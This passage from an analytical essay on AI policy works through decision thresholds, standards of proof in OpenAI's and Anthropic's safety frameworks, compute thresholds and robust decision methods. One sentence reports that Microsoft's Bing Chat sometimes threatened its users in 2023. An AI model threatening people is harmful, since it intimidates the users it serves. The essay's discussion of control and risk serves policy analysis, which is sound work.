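where p is now the probability before the test. For an official who starts at 1%, the bar is about 5, so she should act only on a result that is at least five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. For an official who starts at 20%, the bar is 0.2. He should act unless the result is at least five times as likely from a safe model, which reverses who has to produce the evidence, whoever ought to bear that burden. Both officials accept the same costs and benefits.

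Supporters of if-then commitments say that people like these two can still agree on a trigger, but that depends on the test. The next table compares two invented tests, again with c/b at 1/20. The last column gives the starting probabilities at which a person should respond to a positive result and hold off after a negative one.

| Test | Positive if the model is dangerous | Positive if it is safe | Starting probabilities at which the result decides |
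|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 15% | 0.8% to 30% |
| Poor | 60% | 30% | 2.4% to 8% |

With the good test, both officials should base their decision on the result, so they can commit to acting on it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. With the poor test, the result should not change either official's decision. Given their forecasts, the first should never act and the second should always act.

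The evidence suggests that many current tests are closer to the poor one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study of benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless, which found that many mostly reflected the systems' general capabilities. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites work showing that even sophisticated capability tests miss how risks develop in the real world, especially when attackers adapt. Neither finding gives the rates of false and missed alarms for any developer's trigger, so an outsider can't say how wide a range of forecasts a given commitment could accommodate.

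Mengesha also describes harms that a simple estimate of c and b might omit. False alarms damage a safety policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. If a false alarm makes people ignore the next real one, c includes that harm as well as the wasted protections.

### "Cannot rule out"

In 2026, OpenAI had to choose a standard of proof for its model GPT-6 Astra. Its internal rules for dangerous abilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, define two levels. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical must have them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without much human help, it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets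 given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations of Astra were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". The company immediately expanded its safety testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that the model might be Critical. On 1 September, after more tests, the company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra met the threshold. Two days later, it announced the release, with stronger protections, in *Safety overview* (2026).

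"Cannot rule out" sets a lower bar for p than "believe" does. If OpenAI would act on a 5% chance that a model is Critical, it is treating the benefit of a needed response as at least 19 times the cost of a needless one. A company that acts only when the chance is above 50% needs to think only that the benefit is at least as large as the cost. By using the lower bar, OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it believed that Astra was Critical. The lower bar made sense for the August response because extra testing and a partial pause cost less than withholding a finished product.

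Nobody can rule anything out completely, so "rule out" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how small a chance counts as negligible. OpenAI did not publish a number for this. Two engineers could both follow the rule sincerely and reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one treats a one-in-ten chance as negligible and the other sets the limit at one in a thousand.

OpenAI had used a still lower bar the previous winter. It reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI would plan from then on as though each new model could reach the High level, with no test result required. This policy suits someone whose starting probability, after seeing such fast progress, is already above c/(c + b).

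Anthropic took a similar step when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, then required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. It had not established that the model had the ability, and it applied the protections as a precaution.

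The same version of the policy included two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher one if it could speed up AI progress dramatically, which Anthropic took to mean fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate into one. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the response to such an estimate would depend on the standard of proof. A company that acts when it cannot rule out a doubling would have to respond, while one that waits for clear proof would not. METR was not applying Anthropic's rule and may have measured a different kind of progress, so its estimate doesn't show that Anthropic crossed the threshold.

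Competition can also raise the probability needed to justify safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This fits the formula. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, protecting one more model prevents less harm, so b falls and c/(c + b) rises. Anthropic still has to judge how many criminals would switch to the rival's model.

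### Waiting for evidence

Many politicians, investors and researchers want governments to wait for better evidence before regulating AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell collect several examples. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren opposed a 2024 California AI safety bill because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should not change existing rules until they understand what risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues wrote that policymakers considering "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks.

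Bommasani and his colleagues' position is the easiest of these to defend, because it follows from the formula. The likelihood ratio needed to justify a measure is proportional to c/b. Suppose an official puts the chance of danger at 1%, and a needless ban does as much harm as a needed ban prevents. She should ban the model only on evidence that is at least 99 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. If registering the model with the government does a thousandth of the harm that a needed registration prevents, the required ratio is about 0.1. That is below 1, so she should require registration before seeing any evidence.

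Casper and colleagues draw this distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (like a ban on an ingredient), and process regulation, which governs how they do it (like a labeling requirement). They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection would produce the missing evidence. If a rule requires developers to register models above a certain cost or amount of computing power, they argue, the harm from covering a company needlessly is practically negligible, because it amounts to some extra paperwork. They concede that the fifteen process measures they list can impose burdens, but say these are generally far lighter than those of substantive rules.

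Even so, c could be considerable for some of the fifteen. An independent assessment of a frontier model takes skilled people and access to confidential systems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers not to write down dangers that a plaintiff might later find, and they want courts to compare developers' documents. Requiring those documents therefore gives developers more paperwork and a higher risk of losing lawsuits. Opponents also fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which they consider the point of evidence-based policy. Their reply is convincing about future laws, but developers would still face the legal costs.

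People who want to wait often point out that advanced AI hasn't caused a catastrophe yet. This is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because we would expect calm at this stage whether or not dangerous AI is coming. Casper and colleagues compare AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. Even if each flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 69% of the time, so engineers who took them as proof of safety were relying on weak evidence.

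Evidence also depends on who releases it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues say Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on them. If developers tend to keep bad news private, they are almost as likely to stay silent about a dangerous model as about a safe one, so their silence should barely lower anyone's estimate of danger.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries asked for more evidence to delay regulation. The comparison shows that companies can ask for evidence in bad faith, but not how much evidence AI regulation should require. Tobacco and climate change are famous cases because the warnings were right. A fair comparison would also include false alarms and the costs of acting on them.

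Anyone who recommends waiting is also making a forecast, because waiting makes sense only if the evidence will arrive long enough before the danger to leave time to respond.

### Deriving a threshold from an accepted risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a rule might say that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. They propose that a company or regulator first set these limits, then map how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and finally set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit.

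A simplified example with invented numbers shows the assumptions the method would make explicit. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model enables a biological attack that would otherwise have failed. If her analysts think there is a 10% chance each year that a serious group will attempt an attack using the model, the model can raise the attempt's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points without exceeding her limit. If they think the chance of an attempt is only 1%, the model can raise it by a full percentage point. Anyone who sets the capability threshold directly therefore takes a position on the ratio of accepted risk to the frequency of attempts, just as a budget implies only the product of probability and effectiveness.

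Regulators in other industries state their limits as probabilities. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI regulators can't copy much from these limits because they vary so widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that acceptable yearly probabilities range from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Some regulators are also deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and one in 10 million for one that kills 100, so an accident that kills ten times as many people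 must be a hundred times less likely.

The way regulators group risks matters, as does the way analysts split scenarios. American regulators once set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI developer that adds a new category of danger to its policy and keeps the old limits for the others accepts a larger total risk.

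Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. They say this can make thresholds too strict, since criminals may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Developers may also accept different levels of risk in different areas without noticing. But Koessler and colleagues advise against basing decisions on risk estimates alone. There are few past AI accidents from which to estimate probabilities, the relevant information is split between companies that know their models and governments that know about potential attackers, and a company that has to stay under a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

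This advice weakens the objection that stated probabilities are too unreliable to use. Even an unreliable estimate can show that two thresholds imply risks a thousandfold apart, or that a threshold makes sense only if almost nobody ever attempts an attack. Koessler and colleagues also argue that companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they estimate it.

Current policies partly account for likelihood. OpenAI says in its framework that it evaluates the likelihood of severe harm when it deploys a model, taking its safeguards into account, but it defines the High and Critical levels by what a model can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed after its publication in July 2025, goes further. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. They must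 also assess how probable and how severe the harms are, though they may do so in words. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for improvements made after testing. The code does not set an acceptable probability, so each developer can choose its own.

### The forecast of speed

A trigger also has to leave time for the response. If a response takes T months and a capability doubles every d months, it will be ready in time only if the trigger is below the dangerous level by a factor of at least

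2^(T/d)

METR reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a recent doubling time of about four months, for tasks completed with an 80% success rate. The next table shows how far below the danger level the trigger must be at each speed.

| Time the response takes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
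|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times below | 2.8 times below |
| 12 months | 3.3 times below | 8 times below |
| 18 months | 5.9 times below | 23 times below |
| 24 months | 11 times below | 64 times below |

Task length is a rough measure of danger. Some dangerous abilities might appear suddenly, and others might depend on laboratory skills that improve slowly. But the calculation applies to any ability that grows steadily, and it can also be used to find the rate of progress that a threshold implies. Suppose a government says it will begin an 18-month programme to protect power grids when AI systems can carry out hacking operations half as long as those it considers dangerous. The programme will finish in time only if the length of operations AI systems can carry out doubles every 18 months or more slowly. A government that waits until the danger level to begin the programme is assuming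 that progress will stop.

If the government sets the trigger for the wrong speed, its 18-month programme will be ready too early or too late. With the 23-fold margin and a doubling time that turns out to be seven months, the programme will be about 13.5 months early. With the sixfold margin and a doubling time that turns out to be four months, it will be about 7.7 months late. Suppose each month late is 20 times as bad as each month early. The larger margin is then better whenever the faster speed has a probability above 8%. An official who accepts this weighting and still chooses the smaller margin must think that a four-month doubling time has a probability below 8%.

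OpenAI's levels suggest how much time a government might have to respond. In December 2025 the company began planning as though any new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Less than eight months later, in August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A government that had started an 18-month response at the December announcement would have been ready in June 2027, ten months after the August warning.

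Some responses need much less warning. A developer that pauses its own training stops its capabilities from growing while it builds safeguards, so its margin only has to cover the gap between tests. If it tests every three months, the margin must be a factor of 1.7 when capability doubles every four months and 1.3 when it doubles every seven. This is a good argument for if-then commitments that end in a pause, because they depend far less on a forecast of speed. But a pause stops only the developer's own models. Rivals may keep going, and the pause doesn't shorten the time needed to pass a law or rebuild a power grid.

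The EU code deals with the problem by requiring a forecast. For each tier of risk, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. A developer that signs the code therefore can't claim that its thresholds need no timeline.

Uncertainty about where the danger level is makes all of this harder. Mengesha describes climate experiments in which players have to contribute money to keep their group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the players don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Each player expects the others to give less, so each gives less. AI developers who disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and can't see each other's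 plans may behave the same way.

### Thresholds of computing power

Laws often use the computation used to train a model as a trigger, because officials can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies from 10^26 operations. A 2023 American executive order used the same threshold until Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025.

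The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 18 months. At that pace, a legislature that chooses a threshold of 10^26 instead of 10^25 delays its law's effect on the leading developers by about a year and a half.

Estimating how many models each law will cover also takes a forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass 10^26 operations, counting only those that are highly cited, widely used, record-setting or otherwise notable. The first to pass was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The paper's three scenarios differ in how much companies invest, how many models they release and how many of those come close to the largest.

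| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI's staff checked the scenarios against their own forecasts, and lowered the investment assumed in the median and aggressive ones because total electricity demand in 2030 would have been unreasonably high. The counts are likely to be too low for thresholds far behind the leading models, since less notable models are missing. All versions built on one training run count as a single model.

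Suppose a California agency has enough staff to supervise 60 models. In the conservative scenario, it could supervise every model above the threshold until about 2030. In the median scenario, it would run out of staff around the start of 2028 if the number of models grows steadily, and in the aggressive scenario it would already be short in 2027. Legislators who fix both the threshold's number of operations and the agency's budget have assumed something close to the conservative scenario, unless they expect to change one of them.

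The EU has faced this problem sooner. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that tens more would probably pass that threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The European Commission can change the number without a new law, but had not committed to doing so.

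Whether the threshold is out of date depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model trained with 10^25 operations could help someone make a virus in 2023, it still could in 2030, when hundreds of companies might be able to build one. The threshold should then stay where it is, or even fall, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation. If the danger comes mainly from models that can do things nobody has yet prepared for, the threshold should rise with the leading models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 of the notable models released in 2030 will have used more than a tenth of the computation of the largest one. A fixed threshold would also cover many smaller models, of a kind defenders have had years to get used to.

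Koessler and colleagues recommend using computing power only as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely, and basing the more burdensome responses on capabilities. Casper and colleagues defend the use of computing power on similar grounds for light duties such as registration. In the terms of the treatment threshold, many false alarms are acceptable when a duty has a small c. The EU's duties are more burdensome than registration, so the Commission has more reason to care how many harmless models the threshold covers.

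Even the count of models over the threshold depends on the standard of proof. Besides the 33 models, Epoch AI found 22 that it believed were under 10^25 operations but could not confidently rule out. Its estimates for models whose developers disclose too little rely partly on test scores, and when it checked this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Developers know their own figures and must notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold. But an inspector who could check them only against outside estimates would investigate 33 models if she included only those she believed were over the threshold, and 55 if she also included those she could not rule out.

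## Working back from a policy to the probabilities it needs

A government can do this arithmetic before it chooses a policy. Officials list the options and the possible futures, estimate how each option would turn out in each future, and calculate the odds at which the best option changes. Only then do they ask people who disagree about AI whether they think the actual odds are higher or lower than that. Someone who refuses to put a number on the chance of very capable AI arriving within five years may still be willing to say that it is less likely than not.

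Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper, contrast this order of work with the usual one, in which people agree on assumptions before analysing their options. They doubt that agreement on assumptions is worth much when forecasts are poor, and would rather seek agreement on actions. In an American survey, economists gave ranges that were supposed to contain the next year's growth 90% of the time. Between 1993 and 2010, growth fell outside the range in six years out of 18, about three times as often as it should have.

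One of their examples is a choice between mobile and central clinics for vaccinating children as cheaply as possible. An analyst could test both kinds under many conditions and choose the one that is cheaper across the widest range. That choice gives every condition the same weight, with the problems that brings. She could instead work out how expensive travel has to be for families before mobile clinics become cheaper, and ask local officials whether travel costs more or less than that.

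### Mapping the invented example

In the table of losses for Watch, Build and Emergency, let s be the probability of the short case and m the probability of the medium case. The long case has the remaining probability, 1 − s − m. Compared with Watch, Build loses 40 points less in the short case, 20 less in the medium case and 6 more in the long case. It is better on average if 40s + 20m is greater than 6(1 − s − m), which simplifies to

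46s + 26m > 6

Compared with Emergency, Build loses 30 points more in the short case, 5 less in the medium case and 32 less in the long case. It is better on average if

62s + 27m < 32

Build is the best option when both conditions hold. The next table applies the conditions to five people with different forecasts. It shows the expected loss of each option, so the best option in each row is the one with the lowest number.

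| Forecast (short / medium / long) | Watch | Build | Emergency | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 10% / 88% | 7.8 | 10.2 | 38.3 | Watch |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 23.2 | 16.8 | 34.5 | Build |
| 35% / 30% / 35% | 47.7 | 29.8 | 32.0 | Build |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 62.4 | 37.6 | 30.5 | Emergency |
| 35% / 50% / 15% | 55.3 | 32.2 | 29.0 | Emergency |

When the medium case has a probability of 30%, the choice changes from Build to Emergency once the short case passes 38.5%. The people who put the short case at 10% and 35% both choose Build, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The person at 50% chooses Emergency, so that person and the one at 35% need to discuss their forecasts, even though they are closer together than the first two.

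A debate only about the chance that AI arrives soon would miss disagreement about the chance that it takes a long time, which also affects the choice of policy. Two of the five people put the short case at 35%. One gives the long case the same probability and chooses Build, while the other gives it only 15% and chooses Emergency. Emergency laws do most of their damage if AI takes a long time, so they look better to anyone who thinks that is unlikely. If the long case were impossible, Emergency would be best whenever the short case had a probability above 14%.

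The losses also show how strongly each person should object if her preferred policy is not chosen. By her own forecast, the person at 10% would expect to lose 17.7 more points under Emergency than under Build. The person at 50% would expect to lose 7.1 more under Build than under Emergency, and the person at 35% would lose only 2.2 from a switch to Emergency. New evidence is most valuable to people near a threshold where the preferred policy changes. A study that moved someone from 35% to 40% would change her choice, but a move from 10% to 20% would not.

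### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robust Decision Making can include this step after its search for futures in which a policy fails. *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) included it in a study of whether governments should add subsidies for cleaner energy technology to a carbon tax. In standard economics, a tax alone is the cheaper way to cut emissions unless the first buyers of a new technology also benefit everyone else, for example by bringing its price down or showing that it works. Nobody knew how large those benefits would be.

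Robalino and Lempert built a computer model in which businesses choose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The businesses differ in what they want, learn from one another's experience, and may pay less for a technology once more of them use it. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995 and that didn't let a new technology spread from 1% to 50% of users in under 20 years. This left a sample of 1,611 futures, in which yearly carbon emissions over the following century varied from about a billion tons to more than 30 billion.

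They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but fell back to its starting level if the economy stopped growing. The subsidy ended permanently if the cleaner technology passed 50% of the market, or if it had not reached 20% after 15 years. The subsidy alone was never viable, so the choice was between the tax and the combination.

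Robalino and Lempert asked "what likelihoods would cause a decision-maker to prefer one policy to another?", where a conventional study would have estimated the probability of each future. They drew a map with the probability that early buyers bring large benefits to others on one axis and the probability that climate change does serious damage on the other. The tax alone was better where both probabilities were low, and the combination was better elsewhere. A policymaker needed to put only about 1:2 odds, or one chance in three, on the benefits being important to prefer the combination. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still describes the method as a way to make better decisions rather than better predictions. A map like this serves that aim because its readers supply the probabilities.

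People can also use a map to decide what evidence to look for. In Robalino and Lempert's model, the cost of a technology after N units have been adopted is the cost of the first unit multiplied by N^(−β), so a higher β means the cost falls faster with use. They found that a β of about 0.1 was enough to justify the subsidy if businesses had varied preferences and disliked risk. At that value, each doubling of the number of units cuts the cost by about 7%. They cite an estimate for natural gas turbines that is six times as high, which gives a cut of about 34% per doubling. Someone who doubts that subsidies work can compare the 7% with the record of a particular technology, which is much easier than defending a forecast of the whole century.

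The probability of one in three also depends on equal weights. The model had too many uncertain inputs to put on a map, so Robalino and Lempert chose the five that mattered most and merged four of them into an index with six levels. They drew the map from a smaller grid that combined these six levels with three levels of climate damage, rather than directly from the 1,611 futures. The lowest level of the index represented a world in which early buyers bring little benefit to others, and the other five levels shared the remaining probability equally. Someone who thinks the benefits are real but probably small would need a probability higher than one in three before preferring the combination.

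Robalino and Lempert also searched about 5,000 other combinations of inputs for cases where the tax alone would win. Besides the corner of the map, they found such cases when businesses learned nothing from one another, when businesses learned little and all wanted the same things, and when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. In some other cases, results varied so much from run to run that they couldn't tell which policy was better. They called their models and data "very crude", and said they could tie only one of the index's four inputs, and probably a second, to real data. A policymaker could use the map to see which questions matter, but would struggle to work out exactly where on it the real world is.

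### Open models and superintelligence

The same procedure works without a computer model when a proposal has only a few options and futures. One example is the only category of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor do not call "no regret" in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say the measures in this category would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The measures include promoting competition through open releases of AI models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators that ideally compete with one another. They advise governments to "cautiously pursue" these measures for now, and to become better prepared to change course if the trajectory of AI changes.

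Let q be the probability that AI becomes superintelligent in a way that makes open models dangerous. Let G be the benefit of open releases if AI stays normal, and H the extra harm they do if it doesn't. Open releases are the better choice if (1 − q)G is greater than qH, or

q < G/(G + H)

This reverses the doctors' treatment threshold, because here the government acts when the danger is unlikely enough. The middle column of the next table gives the highest probability of superintelligence at which open releases are still right. The last column assumes that the government notices the danger and changes course in time to prevent 90% of the extra harm.

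| Harm if superintelligent, compared with benefit if normal | Open releases are right below | If changing course prevents 90% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 91% |
| 10 times | 9% | 50% |
| 100 times | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate q, G or H. Their advice is sound for someone who thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance and the harm would be ten times the benefit. If she instead thinks the harm would be a hundred times the benefit, she should follow the advice only if she expects changing course to prevent at least 81% of the harm. So for anyone who takes superintelligence seriously, the case for openness depends largely on readiness to change course.

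The word "cautiously" can also be translated into probabilities. Suppose the harm is 100 times the benefit, and a government can permit open release of models only after they have fallen a year behind the best ones. Suppose also that this delay keeps 80% of the benefit and 20% of the harm. Unrestricted release is then best if the probability of superintelligence is below 0.25%, and delayed release is best between 0.25% and 3.8%. Above that, the government should discourage open releases altogether. These numbers are invented, but they show that a cautious policy can suit people whose forecasts differ up to fifteenfold, provided the delay removes a much larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

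How well a government can change course depends on the measure. A parliament can merge competing regulators within a few years, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Changing course on open releases would prevent only harm from later models. The four measures therefore have different thresholds, and a government might reasonably promote competition among regulators at a probability of superintelligence that would rule out open releases.

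A government also needs to know when to change course. Robalino and Lempert wrote stopping rules into their subsidy from the start, using market shares and a deadline that any official could check. Narayanan and Kapoor give no such sign in their recommendation. Elsewhere in the essay they say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, and one of these could serve as a trigger. For instance, they expect AI to affect the economy over decades, so rapid automation across many industries would count against their view. But if a dangerous model appeared before its economic effects did, that sign would come too late, and the last column of the table would no longer apply.

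Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation. They say that estimates of AI risk have no past cases or precise models behind them. The procedure partly meets this objection, because it only requires judging whether the risk is above or below 1% or 9%. Their more serious objection is that the consequences of each policy are uncertain in direction as well as size. Keeping powerful models in a few companies might itself be dangerous, because thieves could steal them, one flaw could affect every product built on the same model, and only the companies' own researchers could study them closely.

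That argument changes H. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that openness makes superintelligence harder to control and a 40% chance that it makes control easier by the same amount. The average harm is then a fifth of H, and if H is 100 times the benefit, her threshold rises from 1% to 4.8%. If she thinks openness is as likely to help with control as to hinder it, open releases are right whatever the probability of superintelligence. Her policy would then need no forecast of superintelligence, but it would rest on a judgment about the effects of openness that many of her critics would reject. The two sides may spend most of their time debating whether superintelligence is coming when they are divided over how openness affects control.

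### Setting thresholds before estimating risk

Aryeh Englander, then a doctoral student studying how to estimate AI risk, outlined a similar order of work in a comment on a blog post about "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He argued that people in policy care about this number mainly because it affects how much they would sacrifice to reduce the risk, so the first step is to find, at least roughly, the values at which a decision would change. If a government would do the same thing at every value between 10% and 90%, it doesn't need to know where in that range the true figure lies.

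The second step is to estimate a rough range of plausible values. Englander would combine expert judgments with model results, weighting them by factors such as track record and likely bias. If the whole range falls between two thresholds, the work is finished. If it crosses one, the third step is to ask whether more analysis would be worth doing. In the invented example without the medium case, where the thresholds are 13% and 52%, a government whose experts all gave answers between 20% and 45% could choose Build and stop there.

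If more analysis is worthwhile, Englander would break the question into smaller ones, put each to the relevant experts, such as machine learning researchers or economists, and test again whether a better answer could change the decision. He looks especially for cases where an expert says that if she agreed with a colleague about one thing, she would also agree with him about another, because this identifies a disagreement that matters.

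Englander's outline still requires a forecast but limits how accurate it has to be, so it is less demanding than the usual approach but more demanding than asking people which side of a line they are on. The first step is only to find roughly where the thresholds are. He called deciding exactly where they belong a much more difficult question, and he was still working through the literature on it. It is also often hard to find out where experts actually disagree. The first phase of a project he worked on produced a 147-page map of the arguments about AI risk, which its members published before it was complete.

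### Where the procedure can mislead

The lines on the map are only as accurate as the loss estimates behind them, which in AI policy are mostly guesses. Suppose the medium case has a probability of 30%. If the loss from emergency laws in the long case is 25 points instead of 40, the line between Build and Emergency moves from a 38.5% probability of the short case to 28.5%. The person who puts the short case at 35% should then switch to Emergency, while the people at 10% and 50% keep their choices. An analyst can repeat the calculation with several sets of losses and report whose choice stays the same in all of them. But if most people are near a line, the map will be of little help, and they would do better to debate the losses.

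A map is also hard to draw for more than three futures. The Centre for Future Generations used five, so a reader would have to supply four probabilities, too many to show together on paper. Analysts can simplify by merging futures, as Robalino and Lempert did, but each merger fixes some weights before anyone has been consulted. Their index raised and lowered four inputs together, so it could not represent a world where costs fall quickly but businesses learn nothing from one another. One safeguard is to compare only two policies at a time. Each person can then supply her own probabilities and see which policy does better, without a map.

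Any list of futures may leave out some that nobody has thought of, but officials can work backwards here too. Suppose the person with a forecast of 10%, 30% and 60% sets aside a 10% chance for something not on the list and scales down the rest in proportion. Emergency would overtake Build only if it did about 160 points better in the unlisted future, while the largest gap between them in the table is 32. For the person with 35%, 30% and 35%, a difference of 20 points would be enough. The first person's choice of Build is therefore much safer against surprises, unless she thinks the unlisted future might include a catastrophe that only emergency laws could prevent. Robalino and Lempert's search for counterexamples can't help with unlisted futures, because a computer can search only the futures that its model can represent.

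Finally, the procedure can't separate probabilities from stakes. Someone's opposition to open releases doesn't show whether she thinks superintelligence is likely or thinks the harm would be very large. Officials who want to know why people disagree have to ask about the harm and the probability separately, and let each person calculate her own threshold. Some people may find that they support the same policy but disagree about every number behind it.

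## Evidence on whether stated probabilities improve decisions

Officials who work out which probabilities would justify a policy still have to ask someone how likely the relevant events are. Asking is worthwhile only if the estimates lead to better decisions, and researchers have run few tests of whether they do.

People who want officials to state probabilities as numbers often cite the 1961 plan to invade Cuba. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan and agreed among themselves that it had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The invasion failed within days. The story shows that a vague phrase can mislead a president,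 but it doesn't show that Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had seen the 30% estimate.

### Words and percentages in national security

Intelligence agencies have long preferred to express likelihood in words. A 2015 memorandum from the US Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts not to use percentages for this purpose. Defenders of the practice worry that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, so leaders will act too boldly on it. They also worry that analysts who think in words will make mistakes when they convert judgments into numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested both concerns on 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public recruited online.

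To test the concern about boldness, the researchers asked people to judge invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and support for local forces fighting an insurgency. In one version of the hostage case, some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. Participants then rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

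| Group | Change in support for acting when participants read percentages |
|---|---|
| 199 officials, hostage case only | −0.81 |
| 208 officials, all three cases | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| Online participants, all three cases | −0.45 |

Percentages didn't make anybody bolder overall. The 199 officials who judged only the hostage case were also more willing to wait for information when they read percentages (average rating 4.11) than when they read words (3.14). Percentages had little overall effect on the 208 officials who judged all three cases, although they lowered support by 0.92 points on the same version of the hostage case. The evidence that percentages made officials more cautious therefore comes mostly from the hostage case.

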